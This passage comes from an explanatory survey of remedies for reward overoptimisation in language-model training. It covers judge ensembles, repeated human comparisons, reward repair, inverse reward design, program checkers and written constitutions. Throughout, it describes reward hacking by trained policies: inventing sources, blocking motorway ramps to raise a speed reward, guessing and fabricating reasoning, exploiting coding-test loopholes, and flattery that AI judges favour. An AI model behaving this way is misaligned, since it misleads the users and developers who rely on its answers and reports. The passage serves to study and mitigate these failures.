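Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five judges to choose among a small language model's 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Going by the reported averages, at least one answer was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems, but choosing by the judges' mean score gave a correct one for only 12. None of the more elaborate rules was reliably better than the mean. On average, panels of five chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, and their scores were less inflated.

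Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less, such as one network with several output layers, or a single reward model whose parameters are the average of several others'. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the first has a drawback, because reward models with more in common tend to share more errors.

Another option is to have one reward model output a range of scores, as in the distributional models described earlier. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows how to turn such a range into a single cautious reward for training. This avoids running several models, but a narrow range around the wrong score would give no warning of the error.

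### Collecting new judgements where the policy has moved

Finding an error that the reward models share requires evidence from outside them, most directly people's judgements of the policy's current answers. In the earlier history example, the comparisons could not rule out a reward for inventing sources. A policy that exploits this reward writes many answers with invented sources. If developers collect comparisons of these answers and labellers check the sources, the next reward model can learn to penalise invented ones.

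Repeating this process reduces overoptimisation without ending it. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was robust, but it discards the policy's progress from previous rounds. When they started from a later policy, training often failed to recover from overoptimisation in the early rounds. Combining the comparisons from every round worked best in their experiments, but each new reward model then takes more compute to train than the last.

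New labels correct only the faults that labellers notice. If citations make an answer look better and nobody checks them, another round of comparisons will strengthen the reward for inventing them.

### Repairing a reward that someone wrote

For many tasks outside language, an engineer can write a reward that is nearly right. Learning a new reward from comparisons would waste the engineer's knowledge. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it.

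The method trains a policy on the written reward plus a correction. People then compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method uses their answers to adjust the correction, then repeats the process. Suppose the written reward is average traffic speed, and it gives 10 points to a policy that blocks the motorway ramps and 6 to ordinary driving. If people prefer ordinary driving, the correction could fit that preference by raising the score for ordinary driving above 10 or by lowering the score for blocking ramps below 6.

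The method favours the second option because raising the score of the ordinary driving would also reward every mediocre decision in it. When the written reward already ranks a pair as people do, the method discourages changing that reward. Both preferences fade over successive rounds, so they can't permanently prevent a correction that the comparisons require.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and watering tomatoes. Policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. They also all outperformed the reference policy. In every environment except traffic control, the method was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. It still did well when the reference policy acted at random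 and staying close to it would be useless.

The repairs did not always last. When the researchers trained new policies for longer on the final rewards, results in traffic control and pandemic policy held steady or improved, but in insulin dosing they eventually got worse.

The comparisons were also simulated using the true reward. A real evaluator would have to judge whole records of behaviour, each with up to 5,760 decisions in the insulin task, and could miss the long-term harm that the written reward ignores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but their proof assumes error-free comparisons.

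### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a remedy that needs no new judgements. Designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, so a system should treat it as evidence of what they want in those situations and only weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

They give the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tests it on grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. The method assumes that

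P(stated reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(k × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the test setting, and k reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to crossing lava having no penalty and having a 10-point penalty. The test setting contained no lava, so V is the same in both cases and the odds stay even. If a shortcut across lava would save 2 points, a robot that takes the stated reward literally uses it. A robot that allows for both possibilities goes round, because the shortcut would bring a net loss of 3 points on average. The grass penalty, however, changed the robot's route during testing, so it is good evidence that the designer wants the robot to keep off the grass.

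The same reasoning can deal with misleading correlations. In another example, two sensors always agreed on the target's location during testing, and the stated reward happened to use only one of them. When the sensors later disagreed, the robot went to a place that both identified as the target. A comparable chatbot would rely less on its reward for length once long answers were no longer good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where it avoided lava even when none of the designer's terrain categories included it. The method requires a lot of computation. To work out how strongly a stated reward supports a given true reward, the system has to consider every other reward the designer might have written and how a robot would behave under each, so the researchers used approximations. A system that distrusts everything new will also pass up harmless opportunities.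 *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) reduces this problem by proposing new environments to the designer, who writes a reward for each one. For example, a proposed map with lava would let the designer specify how to treat it before the robot encountered any.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the stated reward works well in the setting it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in their benchmarks. Rewarding average speed leads to blocked ramps even on the road the designer had in mind, and inverse reward design would treat them as evidence of what the designer wanted.

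### Checking answers with a program

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, instead of trying to manage the model's errors. Labellers' mistakes and features such as length and tone then no longer affect the reward, so a wrong answer to a sum gets no reward however confident it sounds.

The gap between the check and its purpose returns when only final answers are rewarded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that this encourages models to guess and to make up their reasoning. A valid proof and a fabricated one earn the same reward if they end in the same number. In a test with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and an honest "I don't know" earns nothing, so training on this reward teaches the policy to guess.

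Programming tests have further loopholes, like those that models learned to exploit in Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, described earlier. Developers can write stricter tests and keep them out of the model's reach, but this takes work for every kind of task and closes only the loopholes they think of.

Most requests also have requirements that no test covers. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable or insecure.

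### Written rubrics and constitutions

When no program can check the answer, developers can write down what they want and have an AI judge apply it. They can use the rubrics described at the start or a constitution, which is a set of general principles that the judge uses to compare replies to any prompt. Anthropic introduced the constitution method in 2022.

Writing the standard down solves some of the problems described earlier. Everyone can read a written standard and object to it, whereas the trade-offs in an ordinary reward model emerge from thousands of separate choices. It can also include rules that fixed weights cannot express, such as "be as kind as possible without misleading the user". The judge gets the same instructions for every comparison, so they are no longer hidden context.

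The first problem to return is that some values go unwritten. Five invented artefacts could satisfy the museum rubric described at the start, because it doesn't require the artefacts to exist. General principles are less likely to have such gaps, but they leave more for the judge to decide. For example, principles of honesty and kindness don't determine how blunt to be about a bad speech unless the constitution also covers that.

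Even experts interpret written criteria differently. Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses with a shared rubric. An AI judge would apply the rubric more consistently, but that could hide a real disagreement about what good care is.

The AI judge's errors also carry over into the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that the target becomes a summary of another model's approximation of human values, rather than of the values themselves, and that the policy can learn to exploit that model's blind spots. In the flattery experiments described earlier, for example, AI judges chose flattering answers much more often than people did. A principle against flattery would help only if the judge could recognise flattery.

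Developers can add criteria as they find new faults, as Baldo and colleagues did with penalties that changed during training. They can also check an AI judge against other evidence of quality, but this evidence is weakest on open-ended tasks, where they need it most. Afrin and Shihab set aside two additional judges from different model families to measure quality. The correlation between the two judges' rankings was 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one judge ranked higher tended to rank slightly lower with the other.
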